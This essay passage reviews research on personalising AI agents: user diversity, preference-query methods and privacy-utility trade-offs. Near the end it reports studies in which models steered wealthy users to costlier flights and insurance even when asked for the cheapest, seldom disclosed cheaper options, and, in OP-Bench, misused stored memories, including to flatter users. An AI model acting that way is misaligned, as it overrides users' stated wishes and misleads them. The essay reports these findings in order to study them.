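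Group-level models still have to learn from individuals. Suppose half of users want long replies and half want short ones, equally strongly. A model that pools all their choices finds no preference about length. Kang proves that learning the shared features efficiently requires users whose weights on those features differ in every direction that could change the best reply. With such users, a simple learning method's total loss stays bounded however long it runs, whereas without them the loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions for every method in the broad class Kang considers. A developer who replaced individual records with a few averages before training could therefore remove the differences the model needs to learn from.

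The evidence that personalised reward models work better than shared ones is mixed. Kang cites two 2025 studies, by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Bose and colleagues, in which personalised models did better. A third, by Rezk and colleagues, found that shared models often did as well or better, both at predicting preferences and at producing good replies. These studies compare individual adaptation with no adaptation, so they don't show how much of the benefit would come from adapting to a few cohorts.

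Kang's own results concern how fast a model learns and how much data it needs, not privacy. The 2-bit limit for four groups covers only the choice of weights, so a model can still reveal what it reads in a user's stored memories.

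## How much individual adaptation alignment requires

How much privacy a user has to give up depends on how much individual adaptation is worth having. The 2G² bound implies that an agent needs to reveal little about a user's preferences if it gains little by adapting to them.

Some people think an agent can't be aligned with users who want different things unless it treats them differently. Others think people mostly want honesty, competence and safety from an agent, and that these wants vary little from person to person, so an agent can provide most of the value without a profile of each user. A third group accepts that agents should adapt, but wants them to ask users when a choice arises instead of storing what they learn.

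### One policy for people who disagree

The case for individual adaptation starts from conflicts between users' preferences that no single policy can settle. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), one user prefers a formal reply to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. A shared reward model gives the two replies about the same score, so an agent can't use it to choose which reply to send to each user. More data from the same users won't fix this, because they want different things. If the population is evenly split, the best single policy satisfies half of it, while an agent that adapts to each user could satisfy everyone.

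If the split is uneven, a policy that follows the majority fails the same people every time. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write possible actions for ten characters in a fantasy game. One character, Grog, is a half-orc barbarian who likes direct and aggressive solutions. Even the options labelled as his favourites scored 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited him, compared with an average of 3.46 across all ten characters. Thonet and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's socially careful habits were the cause. New actions written by a model that had learnt from Grog's choices scored 3.30. Grog is fictional and a language model did the scoring, but the case shows how a standard set of options can leave an unusual person without a good one.

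### What most people want alike

An assistant should report prices truthfully, fill in forms correctly and avoid deleting files that its user needs. It can do this without knowing anything about the user's tastes, so its actions need not reveal them. For many tasks, making an agent more capable and honest would probably help people more than giving it a better profile of them.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. They measured how much individual information helps to predict which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. Their model scores a reply y to a prompt x for user u as

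r_u(x,y) = e(x,y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x,y) is a numerical description of the reply, V contains a few directions in which replies can vary, w̄ contains weights that all users share, and δ_u is the adjustment for one user. Setting every δ_u to zero makes the model treat all users alike, so the change in accuracy shows how much the individual adjustments add.

The full model predicted about 67% of choices correctly on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. Removing the individual adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even users who had made at least 250 choices didn't benefit from the adjustments. On both Community Alignment and a second dataset, PRISM, weights fitted to a randomly chosen stranger predicted a person's choices about as well as that person's own weights. The method can find strong individual preferences. When Eldagla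 and colleagues planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

They also found an error in the published code for *LoRe* (Bose et al., 2025), which Kang cites as evidence for personalised models. LoRe learns a set of shared features and then fits a few weights for each new user. The code had stored rejected replies in a different format from preferred ones, so a model could tell them apart by their brackets and quotation marks. Correcting the error lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than a standard reward model.

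These results don't rule out individual preferences. The model got a third of the choices wrong, and some of those choices may reflect tastes it can't represent. The people in these datasets were also judging chatbot replies, and they may differ much more in their tastes in dinners or hotel rooms.

A goal that everyone shares can also require different actions for different people. Everyone wants a dinner that won't make them ill, but ordinary bread is safe for most people and harmful to someone with coeliac disease. Similarly, a truthful explanation of a medical result is little use to a patient who can't understand it. An agent may therefore need personal information about a user even to act on values everyone shares.

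### How many answers an agent needs

Where adaptation does help, an agent may not need to learn much. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes 20 answers to a question such as what to cook for dinner, and the user compares them two at a time. The method keeps track of every set of preferences that fits the user's choices so far. It then pairs the current best answer with the one that could still beat it by the most. Because the method assumes that the user never makes a mistake, each choice rules out many possible sets of preferences at once.

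*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning tastes that apply to many questions. It uses the kind of model that Kang analyses, in which users share a few features but weigh them differently. Once the model has learnt the features from other people, it only has to estimate a new user's weights. The user compares pairs of replies for which the model's predictions are least certain, and 15 such comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Adding features beyond the sixth brought little improvement.

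The table shows how often the personalised result beat the system's default answer. People judged the first three tests by their own preferences, and a language model judged the last.

| Test | Source | 5 answers | 10 answers | 15 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | Pădurean and colleagues | 79.2% | 85.8% | – | – |
| Images | Pădurean and colleagues | – | 79.8% | – | 82.4% |
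| Chatbot replies, 28 volunteers | Shenfeld and colleagues | – | – | 67% | – |
| Chatbot replies, simulated users | Shenfeld and colleagues | 77% | 83% | – | 85% |

The win rates for food probably overstate the value of adapting to individuals. Some of the 20 suggestions may have been better than the default for nearly everyone, and the comparisons would have found those too. To measure the gain from personalisation, the trial would have needed to test the one suggestion that suits most people, but it tested a randomly chosen one, which won 43.8% of the time. Participants had also probably seen and preferred the winning suggestion during the earlier comparisons.

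In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, individual weights raised the win rate by around 10% on PRISM and by more than 25% on a dataset of users with artificial traits, compared with a single shared reward model. However, the PRISM results relied on choices that a language model made on behalf of the participants. Eldagla and colleagues used the participants' real choices and found no gain.

Thonet and colleagues give every user the same questionnaire, with fewer than 100 questions, and learn 20 weights from the answers. In one test, simulated users answered 50 questions by choosing among four explanations. The model then picked a user's favourite explanation on new questions 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did about as well after 16 questions. This method trains a separate model for each user, so the answers can stay on the user's device.

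These simulated users were much simpler than real people. The eight users in the test of explanations differed in whether they preferred simple or expert language, short or detailed answers, and a friendly or impersonal tone, so 3 bits describe any of them completely. Shenfeld and colleagues' dataset had 84 kinds of user, so specifying one takes 6.4 bits.

### Few bits can still be sensitive

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so n of them carry at most n bits. They carry less if the answers are predictable or contain mistakes. As with a cohort label, an agent that knows nothing about its user except five such answers can't reveal more than five bits about that user, however long anyone observes it. A single choice from 20 dinner suggestions reveals at most about 4.3 bits.

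A few bits of information can still do a lot of harm. One answer is enough to disclose a pregnancy or a religious reason for avoiding pork. Designers who want to protect users therefore have to consider both the subject and the number of questions.

### Learning from other people first

A new user can get by with few answers only because the system has already learnt from others. As Kang proved in May 2026, those others must differ enough for the system to learn the shared features efficiently. A simple calculation can confirm that they do. Write λ for one user's weights and average over all users:

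M = E[λλᵀ]

The users are diverse enough if this matrix has full rank, meaning that no feature or combination of features leaves every user indifferent. If nobody in the training data cares about humour, the model can't learn from their choices which replies are funny.

When the condition holds, halving the expected loss takes only a fixed number of extra examples from a stored dataset. In a simulation with ten users and ten features, the agent made most of its mistakes early.

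Kang's theorem covers a fixed set of users, but the same reasoning suggests that a short questionnaire can't be enough for newcomers with rare tastes if nobody like them has contributed data, because the model lacks the features that their answers would be used to weight. The theorem also shows only when a system can learn individual preferences efficiently, not how much users benefit from personalisation. Efficient learning may be possible even where a generic reply would have been good enough.

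### Asking instead of remembering

People's preferences often change with the task. *PrefDisco* (2025) therefore argues that a system should work out a user's preferences for each task separately. In its method, the agent repeatedly chooses between asking about another preference and answering. This would have suited Brian Del Rosario, whose chatbot applied his diet to a holiday during which he hadn't planned to follow it.

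An agent that asks users about their preferences can also avoid guessing the ones they don't state. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), one part of the system interviews a new user and another writes the reply, with instructions to use only the preferences the user stated and neutral defaults for everything else.

An agent that asks users what they prefer can store less about them. If the agent forgets each answer once the task is over, an attacker who breaks into its memory won't find those answers. The agent also has fewer facts to carry from one website to the next. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, agents that hadn't learnt a secret chose a general option far more often than agents that had.

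But asking doesn't reduce what a useful action reveals. Suppose the dinner assistant asks every evening which of the four diets its user follows, orders the matching dish and then forgets the answer. The restaurant still learns 2 bits from the order, just as it would if the assistant remembered. The bound on leakage depends on how well the action suits the user, not on whether the agent remembered the preference or had just heard it.

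Asking can even increase the leakage. If the assistant with the patchy memory asked, it would always order the right dish, but each order would reveal 2 bits instead of 0.64.

Asking users about their preferences also takes up their time. Participants in Pădurean and colleagues' trial spent about seven and a half minutes on each session, which covered 10 or 20 comparisons and a final evaluation. Few people would spend that long every evening helping an agent choose their dinner. An agent could ask only when the answer might change what it does, but it would have to recognise those cases, and someone with a nut allergy couldn't rely on an agent that failed to ask about nuts.

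### When extra data brings less benefit

An agent that does keep a profile may not need a large one. Krause and Horvitz (2010) argue in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services* that each added piece of personal data tends to bring less benefit than the one before and a greater loss of privacy. A search engine that knows its user is a programmer can already guess what they mean by "python", so learning that they visit computing sites adds little. The privacy loss grows because each detail leaves fewer people the user could be. Learning someone's gender does little to identify them among a billion people, but it can identify them when only two candidates remain.

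Krause and Horvitz measure the benefit of knowing a set of attributes A as

U(A) = H(X|Q) − H(X|Q,A)

where Q is the search and X is the website the user wants. This is the number of bits by which the attributes reduce the search engine's uncertainty. The cost C(A) combines the chance that someone could identify the user from the attributes with a score for how sensitive people consider each one. The best set of attributes is the one with the highest U(A) − λC(A), where λ sets how much a loss of privacy counts.

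They tested this on a log of 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers, with 31 attributes such as age group, occupation and whether the user had made the same search before. The benefit levelled off at about 1.92 bits after they had added the 14 most useful attributes. When they instead added attributes in order of privacy loss, the total loss rose slowly at first and then faster. At moderate values of λ, the search engine could therefore get most of the benefit with little loss of privacy.

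Krause and Horvitz chose a value for λ using a survey within Microsoft that drew 1,451 responses. With that value, the best set they found had seven attributes and gave about 1.4 bits, nearly three quarters of the maximum. It left out occupation, the most useful single attribute, because respondents considered it sensitive. Sharing all of a user's topics of interest brought less benefit than sharing the seven attributes, and the exact combination of topics was often unique to one person.

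The proof that benefits fall assumes the attributes are independent of one another once the website the user wants is known. The proof that costs rise assumes the attributes are independent across the population and together fully describe the user. The search data showed both patterns without these assumptions, but a personal agent may face cases where one or both patterns do not hold.

Some facts are useful only in combination. Suppose an assistant is booking a train seat on the shady side, and its user is equally likely to travel north or south, and in the morning or the afternoon. Learning either the direction or the time alone doesn't help it choose, but learning the second fact settles the choice.

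Later disclosures can also do less harm than earlier ones. A hotel already has its guest's name, so further facts can't make the guest easier to identify, and the harm comes from what those facts reveal. Disclosing a diagnosis may do most of the harm, and later details about the treatment may add little.

Designing around the average benefit can also fail users with rare needs. If one user in a hundred has a severe nut allergy, storing allergies adds little to the average benefit, so the system might leave them out, even though the allergy may be the most important fact in that user's profile.

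Krause and Horvitz also consider sharing only the attributes that help with the current request, much as an agent would if it asked each time. They point out that someone could combine what the separate requests reveal. Always sharing the same few attributes avoids this.

### When knowing more makes an agent worse

In Krause and Horvitz's model, an extra attribute can never reduce the benefit, because more information can't increase uncertainty on average. An ideal agent would ignore facts that didn't help, but current agents often act on them, sometimes against their user's wishes.

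Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of invented users. The models had to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options. Rich and poor users made identical requests, but eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to the rich users. The difference was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance.

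This isn't necessarily bad for the user, since a wealthy traveller may prefer a more comfortable seat and a poor one may prefer a cheaper seat. But some of the difference remained when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. The models rarely told users that a cheaper flight was available.

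Such recommendations can also reduce users' privacy. If the agent books the more expensive ticket, the airline gets a clue that its customer is well off. The agent could avoid all of this leakage by booking the cheapest ticket, which is the same for everybody who asks for it.

Hiding the financial part of the profile removed most of the gap, while hiding other parts, such as employment, usually left it in place and sometimes widened it. Stating a maximum price as a number worked better than asking for the cheapest option, and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances but they hardly affected its flight recommendations, so having the data doesn't inevitably lead to this behaviour. The users and inventories were synthetic, and each test involved a single request.

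Memory can also make ordinary conversation worse. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up irrelevant memories, repeat themselves or use what they remember to flatter the user. Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with a simple system that looks up past messages, and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate one. Part of this drop comes from the test's design, since an assistant without memories can't misuse them. The difference between the memory systems is more informative and suggests that a richer profile can make an assistant more likely to use it inappropriately.

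An assistant has to judge whether a preference applies before acting on it. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests this by having models decide whether to ignore a stored preference, take it partly into account or let it determine the answer. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests personalisation together with restraint about sensitive information, so a model can't do well just by using all the user information it has.

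### Limits on personalisation

In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) set out the benefits and risks of adapting language models to individuals and proposed three levels of rules. Governments would set limits that nobody can change, companies could add their own, and users could adjust a model's behaviour within both. They acknowledged that this framework would be hard to implement and enforce.

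This arrangement combines the first two views. Rules about honesty and safety would apply to everyone, so an agent could mostly follow them without a profile of the user. Tone, diet and budget would be up to the user. The difficult cases are those where the safe action depends on a private fact, such as the user having coeliac disease.

The findings of Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that such limits should cover how an agent uses a fact as well as whether it may have it. A user might let an assistant see their income so that it can rule out flights they can't afford, without wanting it to recommend more expensive flights.
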